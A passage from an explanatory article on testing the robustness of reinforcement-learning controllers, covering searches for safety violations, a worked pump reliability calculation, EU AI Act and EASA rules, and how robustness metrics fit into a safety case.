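| CarCircle (driving in a circle) | 0.143 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
| Lunar lander | None found | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Adaptive cruise control | Not possible | 0.110 | 0.138 |

For CarCircle, the best search found a violation at less than half the distance that the single search did. The controller was the same each time, so these distances are upper limits on its tolerance, and a better search might find a lower limit. A search that finds no violation does not prove that a controller is safe, as the first result for the lunar lander shows.

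Comparing runs helped the search find more violations in five of the six systems tested and smaller violations in four. This is a good use for a measure of changed behaviour, because the comparison only guides the search, and a run counts as a failure when it violates the safety requirement. *RL Robustness Analysis* (2024), a short page about the same project, reports that the work found failures standard evaluation had missed. The project tested driving controllers in collaboration with Toyota.

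The size of a deviation alone doesn't determine whether it is dangerous. In CarRun, the search found a violation at a deviation of 0.156, but found none at a deviation of 0.190 in another direction, which weakened steering by 17 percent and speed control by 18 percent.

Requiring every run to succeed is too strict for some machines. A fast pump can always break at the first step, so it has no tolerance if it must never break. Zhang and colleagues leave probabilistic requirements to later work, but the calculation for the pump is simple. Suppose the owner replaces the pump every three steps, has a backup, and requires at least 90 percent of pumps to last until they are replaced. If a fast pump breaks with probability $p$ at each step, it meets this requirement when $(1-p)^3 \ge 0.9$, which allows any $p$ up to about 0.0345. The owner can compare that limit with maintenance records, which is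 easier than deciding whether a robust return of 7.6 is acceptable.

### What current rules ask for

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust but doesn't specify how to measure robustness. Article 15, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires these systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers have to state accuracy levels in the instructions for use, but the paragraph requiring this doesn't mention robustness levels. The Commission is supposed to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

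Technical standards may eventually fill this gap. Tjhay and colleagues matched one of their measures, the number of steps before the power grid fails, to a property called reachability in the standard ISO/IEC 24029-2. They note that the standard mainly suits tasks such as classification and doesn't provide performance measures for the properties it defines.

Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance guide, includes a question about whether a provider has completed and recorded tests under difficult or imperfect conditions. A provider could use a table of perturbed returns to help justify answering yes, even if the returns were bad.

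Article 15 doesn't apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed high-risk uses, such as running power and water networks, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). A system on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly.

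The Omnibus removed machinery from the direct scope of most of the AI Act, including Article 15, and requires the Commission to add matching requirements to the EU's machinery regulation by 2 August 2028. Under the new definition of a safety component, software that only optimises performance has no safety function, but it still counts as a safety component if its failure endangers people or property. A controller like the pump's, which maximises throughput, could therefore qualify if its failure would flood an occupied building.

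Aviation regulators have done more to address learned controllers specifically. Existing software standards such as DO-178 are insufficient for AI because they assume that engineers develop software from written requirements, not from data (Werner, 2026, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing guidance to fill this gap. Its proposed Issue 03, released for consultation, adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which people may have little or no involvement while the system operates. But EASA's plan for binding rules, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, builds on Issue 02, which covers machine learning that assists or cooperates with people. Reinforcement learning, for which robust return matters most, may therefore come under binding rules later than other techniques.

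### A place in a safety case

In many industries, engineers justify a dangerous system with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Suppose the owner wants to run the pump fast, replace it every three steps and rely on the backup if it breaks early. The safety case would need evidence for at least five claims.

| Claim | Main evidence | Contribution of the two metrics |
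|---|---|---|
| Both pumps have to fail before the basement floods | Analysis of hazards | None |
| In service, $p$ stays at or below 0.0345 | Field records and inspections | None |
| At any such $p$, at least 90 percent of pumps last three steps | Worst-case calculation | Robust return, with survival as the reward |
| The backup starts when needed | Tests of the backup | None |
| Someone notices if wear exceeds the limit | Monitoring | Policy deviation, for some controllers |

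A robust return that counts only pumping doesn't support any of these claims. It belongs in the business case, where it shows whether the pump is still worth running as it wears.

Policy deviation can help with monitoring if the controller responds to something that changes with wear. The vibration-sensing controller runs a badly worn pump ($p = 0.05$) slow about five times as often as a new one. A sharp rise in slow running is therefore a reason to inspect the pump, although a faulty sensor could also cause it.
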